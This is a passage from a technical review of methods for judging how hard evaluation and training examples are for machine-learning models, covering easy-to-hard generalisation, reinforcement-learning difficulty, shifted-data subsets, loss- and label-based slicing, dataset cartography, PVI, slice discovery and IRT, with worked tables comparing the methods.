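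The number of difficulty levels also matters. Most of these comparisons used only an easy and a hard group and omitted the medium group between them. When Hase and colleagues tested a wider difference in difficulty, they also found a decline. On college-level science and mathematics questions, training on eighth-grade questions recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade questions recovered 57%.

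The models also differed in how much they had left to learn about answering questions. Hase and colleagues put up to ten solved examples in the prompt of a base model, or trained on 160 examples. They suggest that this draws out knowledge the model already has, whatever the difficulty of the examples. The models in the bin experiment had already been through instruction training, so further examples may have drawn out less.

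In *Easy2Hard-Bench*, Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) used finer difficulty levels and found a pattern much like the later one. They estimated difficulty from the results of people or language models, using IRT or a chess-style rating system that treats each attempt as a game between solver and problem. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on each of seven levels of mathematics problems, and a small chess model on each of seven levels of chess puzzles. The models did best when training and test difficulty were similar, a pattern they call a "generalization ridge". The chess model's ridge covered a wider range of difficulties.

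They compared each result with training on a random mixture of the same size, a control the 2025 study lacks. On both mathematics datasets, models trained on the harder levels did much worse than models trained on the mixture. However, for each dataset they usually trained only one model on a mixture, and they interpolated between the seven levels, so their smooth plots look more precise than the data are.

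### Why reinforcement learning can favour hard questions

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) trained models on a tenth of the available questions. They defined a question's difficulty as the share of attempts that the model itself failed before training, with five attempts per question on GSM8K. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained on GSM8K's test questions.

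| Training questions | Easiest tenth | Medium | Hardest tenth | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

Training on the hardest questions worked best for every model. But it beat training on a random selection by only about one point for Phi-4 and Llama, so the clearer result is that the easiest questions are a poor choice. There is very little evidence that training on hard questions generalises to much harder problems. On a 15-question competition test, the model trained on hard questions solved 40.0%, compared with 33.3% before training, a difference of one question.

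The training method explains much of the preference for hard questions. Pikus and colleagues used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes a group of answers to each question and learns from those that score above or below the group's average. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the question teaches it nothing. For a question that the model solves with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ independent answers is mixed is

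$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

| Chance of solving the question | 2% | 20% | 50% | 90% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mixed group of eight | 15% | 83% | 99% | 57% | 15% |

A question is most useful for training when the model has an even chance of solving it, as in adaptive testing. Choosing hard questions therefore makes sense when the model already solves most questions, but not when it solves hardly any. The results for Llama-3.1-8B fit this account. It started as the weakest of the four models on GSM8K, so even its easiest questions often gave mixed results, and it learnt from them almost as well as from hard ones.

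Several studies are consistent with this. In *Chart-RL* (2026), training on easy chart questions slightly lowered scores on two benchmarks, while training on hard ones raised scores on all the benchmarks. Accuracy levelled off at about 90% on the easy questions and started at about 20% on the hard ones. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model learnt much more slowly from hard programming problems than from easy ones because it rarely solved the hard ones. *Learning from Less* (2026) found that training on easy questions worked slightly better than training on a mixture when data and computing power were scarce.

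Fine-tuning on given answers doesn't require the model to solve a problem before learning from it, but the best difficulty for training examples still varies. According to *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), the best difficulty rises with the amount of training data and the strength of the model. A stronger model, or one with more data, can learn from hard examples without overfitting them, so it benefits from training closer to the difficulty of the test. The training method also matters. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models only on easy problems, and every method improved their results on hard ones except plain supervised fine-tuning, which is the kind used in the bin experiment.

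Mixing difficulties is a reasonable default, except perhaps when the goal is to solve the hardest problems. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) trained models on their own answers with guidance from a teacher model. Models trained on grade-school problems and models trained on very difficult ones had average scores within two points of each other, and both generally did worse than models trained on a varied mixture. But *POPE* (2026) found that adding 256 easy problems to 256 hard ones in reinforcement learning sped up progress on the hard problems at first but lowered the final level. The first study measured average benchmark scores and the second measured success on the hard training problems themselves, so a mixture may be good for general ability and still leave the hardest problems unsolved.

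### Hard to learn from direct training

A model may also fail to learn an example that is in its training set. Chen and colleagues (2026) reported that a model barely improved on some hard mathematics problems under GRPO, even though it occasionally solved them. They called these problems unlearnable. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), Chakma, Sakib and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small Qwen model and 1,023 problems from MATH. The model's success rate on the supposedly unlearnable problems rose by 12 to 13 percentage points in each of five training runs, a little over a third of the rate of improvement on the learnable group.

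The group was unstable. The original rule dropped any problem that earned no reward in at least one run, which left 74 problems when applied to five runs. Dropping only the problems that earned no reward in all five runs left 228. Much of the instability came from measuring difficulty with too few attempts. When Chakma and colleagues tested the same model twice, with 32 attempts per problem each time, the two sets of hard problems differed about 81% as much as sets from separately trained models did.

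They measured agreement as the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in either. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, agreement was only 0.63 to 0.73, and they estimate that reaching 0.90 would take 242 attempts. Pikus and colleagues made five attempts per question on GSM8K, which allows only six different success rates, so some of their "hardest" questions were probably of medium difficulty and the model happened to fail them more often than usual.

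### Shifted data on which better models do worse

All these studies choose a group of examples first and then test how well models generalise to it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for the group instead. They start from shifted test data, meaning data from a different source than the training data, such as X-rays from another hospital system. Their method, OODSelect, looks for a subset of the shifted data that reverses the usual "accuracy on the line" pattern, so that classifiers with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on it:

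1. Train several hundred to several thousand different classifiers on the same data, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out data from the same source.
2. Record which shifted examples each classifier gets right, which gives a response matrix.
3. Choose a subset size. Give every example a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights step by step to make the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the subset as low as possible.
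4. Measure the correlation again with classifiers that played no part in the search.

| Shifted data | Examples | Largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
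| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Selecting the examples that most classifiers got wrong didn't find these subsets. The correlation was close to zero on those examples, whereas it was strongly positive on random subsets. The results held when the search and the final test used different types of network, although the negative correlations were weaker.

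The subsets are closely related to negative discrimination. Let $A$ be a classifier's accuracy on familiar data and $\bar Y_S$ its accuracy on a subset $S$. Leaving aside a rescaling of the accuracies,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,\bar Y_S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\mathrm{Cov}(A,Y_j)$$

Each term on the right measures one example's discrimination, with accuracy on familiar data in place of ability. The sum can be negative even if many of its terms are positive, so better classifiers do not necessarily do worse on every one of the 55,000 X-rays.

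The fall in accuracy on the X-ray subset may also be shallow. The correlation is −0.60 for the subset but 0.86 for the whole dataset. For overall accuracy to rise, accuracy on the other 16,433 images must rise more than three times as steeply as accuracy on the subset falls. The correlation measures only how consistent the trend is, so a hospital would also want to know how many points of accuracy it loses.

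The evidence that the examples in each subset have something meaningful in common is mixed. It is strongest for the X-rays, which come with clinical records. "Pleural Other", a label for less common findings around the lungs, applied to 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set, implying a rate of only about 38% among the images left out. The selected patients also differed from the others in sex and race. Among the wildlife photographs, the selected bobcats were often partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while those left out were often centred and in daylight, like the training images.

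For the other image collections, Salaudeen and colleagues had AI models describe what set the selected images apart. The descriptions included "extreme weather conditions" for sketches and "x-ray or radiographic" for everyday photographs, but the researchers concede that this method didn't give consistent results. They also found that subsets of different sizes overlapped more than expected by chance. This shows that the search is stable, but a search using the same criterion on the same response matrix could find overlapping subsets even if the examples had nothing in common.

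Wrong labels could account for part of the result, since better classifiers are more likely to contradict them. A few thousand wrong labels could pull down the average of a large subset if accuracy on its other examples hardly depended on the classifier's quality. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that label noise would appear among the most misclassified examples, which had correlations near zero, but that group can also contain many correctly labelled images that all the classifiers get wrong. Kaplun and colleagues filtered out suspicious labels for CIFAR-10-Neg, but Salaudeen and colleagues did no such filtering. Experts could test this explanation by relabelling a random sample of the selected examples.

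Salaudeen and colleagues think this happens because the classifiers rely on spuriously correlated features, such as daylight, that help on familiar data but mislead on the subset. In the preprint, they say that the usual positive trend is "often an artifact" of combining different kinds of example, but in the published version they say only that it "can be". The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the subsets range in size from 6% to 77% and the features responsible are mostly unknown.

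The subsets also depend on the pool of models. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models that they hadn't trained on any of these datasets. The models' accuracy on the selected examples rose with their accuracy on the familiar data, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. So the selected examples are hard to generalise to from one particular training set, but may not be from another. This doesn't prove that such models avoid spurious correlations, because their training data may have matched neither set or included both.

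## Comparison with slices based on error rate or loss

OODSelect needs the answers of several hundred classifiers, and IRT usually needs dozens of models. Many analysts have only one or a few models. They can still group examples by error rate, label or loss, and these simpler methods sometimes answer questions that difficulty and discrimination can't.

### Four examples with the same error rate

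Suppose three of six models solve each of the four examples in the table. The models are numbered from 1 (weakest) to 6 (strongest) by their scores on the rest of the dataset, and models 2, 3 and 6 come from the same developer. The last two columns cover only model 6 and use invented probabilities. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

| Example | Solved by models | Error rate | Correlation with rank | Model 6's probability for the right answer | Model 6's loss |
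|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 6 | 50% | 0.88 | 90% | 0.11 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 50% | −0.88 | 5% | 3.00 |
| C | 1, 4, 5 | 50% | −0.10 | 30% | 1.20 |
| D | 2, 3, 6 | 50% | 0.10 | 60% | 0.51 |

Slicing by error rate puts examples A, B, C and D in one group. So does slicing by 1PL difficulty, which ranks examples in the same order as error rate when every model has answered every example. Discrimination, measured here as the correlation between a model's rank and whether it solved the example, separates A from B. The stronger half of the models solved A and the weaker half solved B, so B's answer key is worth checking. C and D both have correlations close to zero and look like noise.

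C and D look different when the analyst groups the models by developer. Only the three models that share a developer solved D, and the other three solved C. A test for differential item functioning (DIF) could detect this pattern, as could an IRT fit with a second dimension.

Six models are too few to confirm any of this. There are 20 ways to choose three models out of six, so if three random models solved each example, a dataset of 1,000 examples would contain about 50 that look like A, 50 like B and 50 like D. If D's pattern appeared far more often than that, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but models 2, 3 and 6 might share something other than their developer.

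Models can also make the same mistakes because some examples are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) calculated how strongly the errors of different models correlate, first adjusting only for each model's ability and then also for each example's difficulty. Adjusting for difficulty made the correlations much weaker, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Difficulty can't explain the contrast between C and D, since their error rates are equal, but in a real dataset an analyst should rule it out before attributing shared mistakes to a shared developer.

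Sorting by model 6's loss gives the order B, C, D, A, with the two examples that model 6 failed at the top. The losses show that the model's confidence in a wrong answer was nearly total on B and much lower on C, which right-or-wrong scoring doesn't record. But model 6's results don't show that three weaker models solved B, so the analyst would have less reason to suspect the answer key. For someone about to deploy model 6, B and C are still the right examples to read first, whatever the other five models did.

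### Slices by label

Many datasets come with labels such as the subject or type of each question. Comparing error rates between labels takes only one model, and the label states what the examples have in common, which an IRT estimate never does. The main danger is chance, because an analyst who tries dozens of labels will find some with high error rates by luck. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a procedure to guard against this:

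1. List yes-or-no properties of the examples, such as "the question is long", before looking at the errors.
2. Split the examples into two parts. In the first part, subtract the model's error rate on examples without a property from its error rate on examples with it.
3. Shuffle the yes and no values among the examples many times to see how large a difference arises by chance. Set a cut-off at which chance would account for an estimated 10% of the selected properties at most.
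4. Recalculate the differences for the selected properties in the second part. Report a property only if its difference has the same direction as before and is at least 10 percentage points.

A test of the procedure used Claude Haiku 4.5 and 160 artificial questions that required looking up a code in linked tables. The model failed 65% of the questions with a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of those with a short one. The procedure confirmed this difference and five others, four of which were closely related to it.

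On samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, the procedure confirmed none of the 48 properties tested, although SliceLine, an algorithm that searches for high-error groups, found such groups in the same samples. The null result is weak evidence because the samples had only 150 and 115 questions. With 75 questions in the first part, half of them in the slice, and an error rate of about 40%, the standard error of a difference is 11 percentage points. In simulations, the procedure confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. Its confirmation rate reached 80% only when the true difference was 36 to 47 points, depending on the benchmark.

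A conventional significance test, corrected for the number of properties, found the same six differences in the artificial questions and gave fewer false alarms. In simulations of LongBench v2 with no real differences, it wrongly confirmed a difference 1.4% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the new procedure. An analyst therefore needs to correct for the number of properties and use a second sample, but doesn't necessarily need the new procedure.

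When a model has a high error rate on a label, its results alone can't show whether that model is weak there or the questions are hard for every model. Running a few other models on the same questions is usually enough to tell, without fitting an IRT model.

### The examples with the highest loss

An analyst who has no useful labels can sort the examples by one model's loss and read those with the highest loss. Loss distinguishes near misses from confident mistakes. If a model assigns a probability of 45% to the right option and 55% to a wrong one, its loss is 0.80. If it assigns only 1% to the right option, its loss is 4.61.

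Examining the examples a model gets wrong can expose shortcuts. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) trained a very small language model on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. They then examined 1,000 training examples that the model had got wrong with high confidence. The model had predicted a contradiction on 46% of these, and in nearly all of those cases the second sentence contained a negation such as "not". It had predicted an implication on another 51%, and in most of those the two sentences shared at least five words.

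These shares suggest two shortcuts but don't prove them, since there are no matching figures for the rest of the dataset. A separate test gives stronger evidence of the word-overlap shortcut. On sentence pairs with many words in common, the model was right 99.8% of the time when the first sentence implied the second and 0.4% of the time when it didn't. Sanh and colleagues also knew from earlier research which shortcuts to look for, an advantage many analysts lack.

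The examples in a high-loss slice usually have high loss for different reasons. Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025), in *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, warn that looking only at misclassified examples groups ambiguous ones with easy ones that the network got confidently wrong. They therefore also measure how much people disagree about an image and how often similar-looking training images have different labels. If a network misclassifies an image whose label people agree on, it may have learnt misleading features. In one case, the network seems to have mistaken the trail behind an aeroplane for part of a bird. If people disagree about the label, the error may be unavoidable. However, their test images had 51 human labels each, which few datasets have.

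Loss measured on one model may not apply to another. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that examples with low loss on smaller language models are likely to have low loss on larger ones. It counted 63.7% of examples as easy for a 3-billion-parameter model and 81.3% as easy for a 14-billion-parameter one. Even if the two models' losses were unrelated, 81.3% of the smaller model's easy examples would be easy for the larger one, so only an overlap well above that would be evidence of agreement.

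Averaging over many versions of a model makes the estimates steadier. Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *ILDAE*, trained RoBERTa-large in twelve ways, with different amounts of data or of deliberately wrong labels, and saved it ten times during each run. They defined the difficulty of example $j$ as

$$d_j=1-\frac{1}{120}\sum_{m=1}^{120}p_{mj}$$

where $p_{mj}$ is the probability that version $m$ gives to the right answer. This is much like an error rate from a pool of 120 close relatives. It discards the information about which versions succeeded, although they ranged from barely to fully trained, so an analyst could also have calculated a rough discrimination from them.

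Varshney and colleagues used these values to choose small subsets, mostly of medium-difficulty examples, for ranking 27 other models. On MNLI, 5% of the examples gave almost the same ranking as the full set, with a Kendall's tau of 0.93. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, 5% gave a tau of only 0.03. Perhaps the models were too similar on WinoGrande for a small subset to rank them.

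The values also helped find faulty and trivial examples in SNLI, an older dataset with the same task as MNLI. After the faulty examples were repaired, the 27 models' average accuracy on them rose from 13.7% to 69.9%. Finding such examples doesn't require a varied model pool, but someone still has to read the difficult ones to tell which are faulty and which are just hard.

### Training dynamics

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, needed only one training run to map a dataset:

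1. Train a model on the dataset for $E$ epochs, or passes through the data.
2. After each epoch $e$, record the probability $p_{je}$ that the model gives to the correct label of training example $j$.
3. Calculate the mean of these probabilities, called confidence, and their standard deviation, called variability:

$$\mu_j=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_{je},\qquad \sigma_j=\sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_{je}-\mu_j)^2}$$

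4. Plot confidence against variability. Easy-to-learn examples have high confidence and low variability, hard-to-learn ones have low confidence and low variability, and ambiguous ones have high variability.

"Ambiguous" here means that the model's predicted probability varied during training, and the example may be clear to a person. Confidence also limits variability. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, $\sigma_j$ can't exceed $\sqrt{\mu_j(1-\mu_j)}$, so an example with a confidence of 0.95 has a variability of at most 0.22. This limit is why the maps have a curved shape.

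Swayamdipta and colleagues then trained new models on a third of WinoGrande at a time and tested them on both WinoGrande and WSC, an independently written set of similar questions.

| Training examples | Accuracy on WinoGrande | Accuracy on WSC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
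| Ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Models trained on the ambiguous third did slightly better on WSC, by 1.6 points, than models trained on the whole dataset, but ambiguous examples also gave better results than random ones on other datasets. Training failed on less than a quarter of the data when only the most ambiguous examples were used, and replacing a few with easy ones fixed this. Hard-to-learn examples often had wrong labels, but they can't all have been mislabeled, because training on them worked better than training on a random third.

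Variability is easy to confuse with discrimination, but it ignores the direction of change. Suppose the probability of the right label rises over five epochs from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on one example, and falls through the same values on another. Both examples have a confidence of 0.5 and a variability of 0.28, so they occupy the same point on the map. If the model improves overall during training, the first behaves like an example with positive discrimination and the second like one with negative discrimination. An analyst who has the recorded probabilities can check their direction without running the model again.

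Researchers still use these maps to judge the quality of a dataset. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) found that 1.3% of examples were hard to learn in a Russian corpus of 49,123 examples, and 18.4% in TERRa, which has 2,337. Removing suspected label errors with another method, confident learning, clearly improved results on TERRa but not on the large, clean corpus. According to the paper, the values depend partly on the type of model used. The maps also describe training data, whereas benchmark examples should normally stay out of training, so an analyst would have to record probabilities on the test examples while the model trains on others.

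### Pointwise usable information

A model's loss can be high on an example simply because the correct label is rare. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, correct for this with a measure called pointwise V-information (PVI):

1. Fine-tune a model on the dataset in the usual way.
2. Fine-tune a second copy on the same labels, but replace every input with an empty text. This copy can learn only how common each label is.
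3. For each held-out example with input $x$ and correct label $y$, compare the probabilities that the two models give to the label:

$$\text{PVI}(x\to y)=\log_2 P_{\text{with input}}(y\mid x)-\log_2 P_{\text{no input}}(y)$$

The result is the number of bits by which the input helped the model. It is negative if the model would have done better by ignoring the input and relying on how common each label is. Suppose 90% of the sentences in a dataset are grammatical, and the model gives the correct label a probability of 50% on one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. The two sentences have the same loss, but the PVI is −0.85 for the grammatical sentence and 2.32 for the ungrammatical one.

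Among examples with the same label, the second term is constant, so PVI ranks them exactly as loss does. If all labels are equally common, the two rankings agree on the whole dataset. PVI therefore adds little to loss for finding the hardest examples in a balanced dataset.

Measuring usable information is more useful for comparing datasets or testing what a model relies on. An analyst can reduce the inputs to one feature, retrain the model and see how much usable information is left. In a hate-speech dataset, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the information that BERT, an earlier language model, could use. A model may therefore need to do little more than spot those words to score highly on that dataset.

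How closely models agree on the PVI of individual examples depends on the dataset. Correlations between the PVI values from four small language models were above 0.80 on SNLI but only 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. Some of the CoLA sentences with the lowest PVI had wrong labels. For instance, the dataset marks "Cynthia chewed." as unacceptable, though many readers would accept it.

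### Slice discovery

Unlike these scores, slice discovery tries to group examples by what they have in common, without labels. An early method, GEORGE, from *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), clusters examples using the classifier's internal representation, the list of numbers that the network computes for each input. It treats each cluster as a hidden subclass and trains a new classifier to reduce the average loss on the worst cluster.

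Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, took the representation from a separate model instead, such as CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space. Their method has three steps:

1. Convert each example into a list of numbers $z_i$ with the separate model.
2. Find groups $S_k$ whose members are similar and on which the classifier makes the same kind of error, by maximising

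$$\sum_i\log\sum_k P(S_k)\,P(z_i\mid S_k)\,\big[P(y_i\mid S_k)\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_k)\big]^{\gamma}$$

3. Compare the average of each group with the representations of thousands of phrases, and use the closest phrase as a description.

Here $y_i$ is the correct label and $\hat y_i$ the classifier's prediction. If $\gamma$ is zero, the groups depend only on how similar the examples are, and a larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to the type of error.

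Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino and earlier methods on 1,235 combinations of a dataset and a classifier with a known weak spot. Domino found 36% of the weak spots, while the earlier methods found at most 23%. On real trained classifiers for everyday images, Domino worked much better with CLIP's representation than with the classifier's own. The gap was much smaller when the weak spot came from a misleading correlation, presumably because a classifier that relies on a cue also represents it. For such correlations, grouping the examples by correct and predicted label worked better than Domino's clustering.

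Later methods try to produce groups that are easier to understand. According to *FailureAtlas* (2025), clusters of failures often lacked a clear theme, so researchers began to tag examples with attributes and then slice by tag. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a classifier that predicts named concepts before it predicts the label. The method clusters the classifier's errors by the concepts that contributed most to them and uses those concepts to describe each slice.

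Language models have slices of this kind too. GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London and that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* that the model may associate cold places with the north. In their method, an algorithm proposes examples that may belong to a slice, and a person confirms or rejects them.

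They tested it on online comments, using the internal representations of Llama 3.1 8B. A few hundred labels were enough to recognise comments about women or Christians with high accuracy. Comments that readers had marked with "disagree" or "sad" were harder to recognise, and in one set-up fewer than 1,000 labels brought no significant improvement. The best result for "disagree" was 85.8% accuracy from 250 labels. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how many comments belong to the slice, because always answering "no" is accurate too when the slice is small. The slices were known in advance, so the test doesn't show how well the method finds unknown ones.

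In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) group mistakes instead of questions. They built a catalogue of error types from the results of 83 models on 35 datasets, with types such as leaving out required details and misinterpreting the question. Two questions on unrelated subjects can then fall into the same group because models fail them in the same way.

### Whether people draw the right conclusion from a slice

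Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether slices help people to understand a model. They showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 photographs that an object-detection network had processed. Domino had selected some of the sets, a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot had selected others, and the rest were random samples of the network's failures. For each set, a student described a group of photographs on which they thought the network did badly. The researchers then found new photographs that matched the description, and counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its average for the object.

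| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random failures | 35% | 6.7 points |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points |

Domino's advantage over random failures is too large to be due to chance, but PlaneSpot's advantage might be due to chance. The percentages cover the 136 of 180 descriptions for which the researchers found enough matching photographs.

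Descriptions were no more likely to be correct when a slice had a clear theme. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the student's description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all sets chosen by the two algorithms. The algorithms search for failures, so they might pick 20 snowy photographs in which the network missed a stop sign even if it recognises most stop signs in snow. All three students who saw the same set gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the sets.

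The same caution applies to IRT. Someone who reads the 50 examples with the most negative discrimination and notices a theme has only a hypothesis, and should test it on new examples with that theme.

### Finding wrong labels

*Annotation Error Detection* (Klie, Webber and Gurevych, 2022) compared 18 methods of finding wrong labels on nine English datasets. It included IRT because the SQuAD audit had linked negative discrimination to faulty questions. IRT came last of the seven methods that classify each label as either wrong or correct. Its overall F1 score, which combines the share of flagged labels that are wrong with the share of wrong labels that are flagged, was 0.00. The best method, which flags every label that differs from a trained model's prediction, scored 0.49.

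IRT's overall score of 0.00 understates how well it did, because the overall score is a harmonic mean, which is zero if a method scores zero on any one dataset. IRT scored close to zero on several datasets, but it scored 0.62 on a dataset about currency exchange, where the best score was 0.70, and 0.29 on a set of news texts, where the best was 0.32.

IRT also had only seven models to work with for text classification and four for the other tasks, compared with 161 systems in the SQuAD audit. With four models, an example can have only 16 patterns of right and wrong answers. Klie and colleagues tried IRT again with predictions from a set of simple classifiers, and it improved only slightly. But those classifiers all used variations of the same representation, so this result doesn't show how IRT would do with a large and varied pool. The comparison does show that counting disagreements with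 the label is the better choice when there are only a handful of models.

Loss and cartography's confidence score both did well overall. Klie and colleagues point out that ranking by loss is practically the same as ranking by the model's probability for the given label. Both methods were far better at finding labels that the researchers had changed at random than at finding real mistakes. Confidence had an average precision of 0.98 on a travel dataset with random errors and 0.25 on film reviews with real ones. Results from artificial errors can therefore greatly overstate how well a method finds real ones.

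Loss-based methods also often miss labels that are inconsistent rather than plainly wrong. In the news texts, annotators had sometimes labelled a sports team as a place and sometimes as an organisation. Among errors of medium difficulty, the loss-based method found 94% of the plain mistakes but only 36% of the inconsistencies. A model trained on such inconsistent labels learns to assign probability to both, so neither gets a high loss.

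### Three scores on the same examples

In *Benchmark Transparency*, Kovatchev and Lease (2024) calculated several scores for the same examples in SQuAD and MNLI. They measured ambiguity with cartography's variability, difficulty with PVI and discrimination with IRT. They sorted the examples by each score, split them into ten equal parts and tested 125 models on each part of SQuAD and ten on each part of MNLI.

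| Score used for slicing | Spread of a model's results, SQuAD | Spread, MNLI | Parts with a changed ranking, SQuAD | Changed ranking, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 8.3 points | 4.9 points | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Difficulty (PVI) | 12.5 points | 21.0 points | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Discrimination | 10.6 points | 7.4 points | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Random parts | 1.2 points | 1.0 points | 0.5 of 10 | 0.5 of 10 |

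The spread is the standard deviation of a model's results across the ten parts. A ranking counts as changed if it differs from the full ranking by more than chance would explain. PVI changed rankings at least as often as discrimination did, although it needs only two fine-tuned models. An analyst can therefore start with PVI or loss to check whether a ranking depends on the mix of examples.

The comparison doesn't show that discrimination is redundant. Kovatchev and Lease found no correlation between the scores on either dataset, so slicing by different scores would group the examples differently. The scores could still be dependent, because a correlation can miss a curved relationship. The SQuAD result for discrimination may also be too favourable, because the values came from leaderboard systems that probably include many of the 125 models tested.

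Kovatchev and Lease also predicted how well models would do on texts from a particular source, based on how the examples from that source differed from the rest. Using these differences reduced the average forecast error from 5.9 to 4.1 points on SQuAD and from 2.1 to 0.9 on MNLI. Difficulty had a weight of 0.88 on SQuAD and 1.00 on MNLI, while discrimination had weights of only 0.10 and 0.34. The lower weights for discrimination are plausible because it describes how models differ from one another rather than how well they do on average.

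IRT difficulty has shown little advantage over the error rate as a guide to what people find hard. In *RIDE*, the error rate had a correlation of 0.34 with human difficulty ratings of mathematics problems, and IRT difficulty had a similar correlation.

### Choosing a method

Labels and loss are the natural starting point for studying one model's failures, and a pool of other models is optional. IRT is worth the effort for questions about the dataset itself, such as which examples separate strong models from weak ones. IRT doesn't show what a group of examples has in common, so an analyst can combine the methods, for example by clustering the examples with negative discrimination and testing any theme they share on new examples.

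| Method | Data needed | What it can find | What it misses | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Right-or-wrong answers from several models | Examples that most models fail | Which models fail them | Ranking examples by difficulty when all models answered everything |
| Slices by label | One model's answers and a label for each example | Weaknesses on a named group | Groups without a label, and small differences in small samples | There are labels for the suspected cause |
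| Loss of one model | The model's probability for each right answer | Confident mistakes | Whether other models fail too | Debugging that model |
| Dataset cartography | One training run with recorded probabilities | Likely label errors, and examples on which the model wavers | Whether better models do better or worse | Checking or selecting training data |
| Pointwise usable information | Two fine-tuned models | Examples whose input misleads the model | Little is gained over loss if labels are balanced | Comparing datasets, or testing what a model relies on |
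| Slice discovery | One model's predictions and a suitable representation | Unlabelled groups with many errors | Groups that the representation doesn't separate | Suggesting explanations to test on new examples |
| IRT with one ability | Answers from a large, varied model pool | Examples that separate models well, badly or in reverse | What the examples have in common, and which ability they need | One ability explains most of the answers |
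| Several dimensions or DIF | A still larger pool, and known groups of models for DIF | Separate abilities, or differences between developers | The cause of the pattern | Models with equal scores succeed on different examples |
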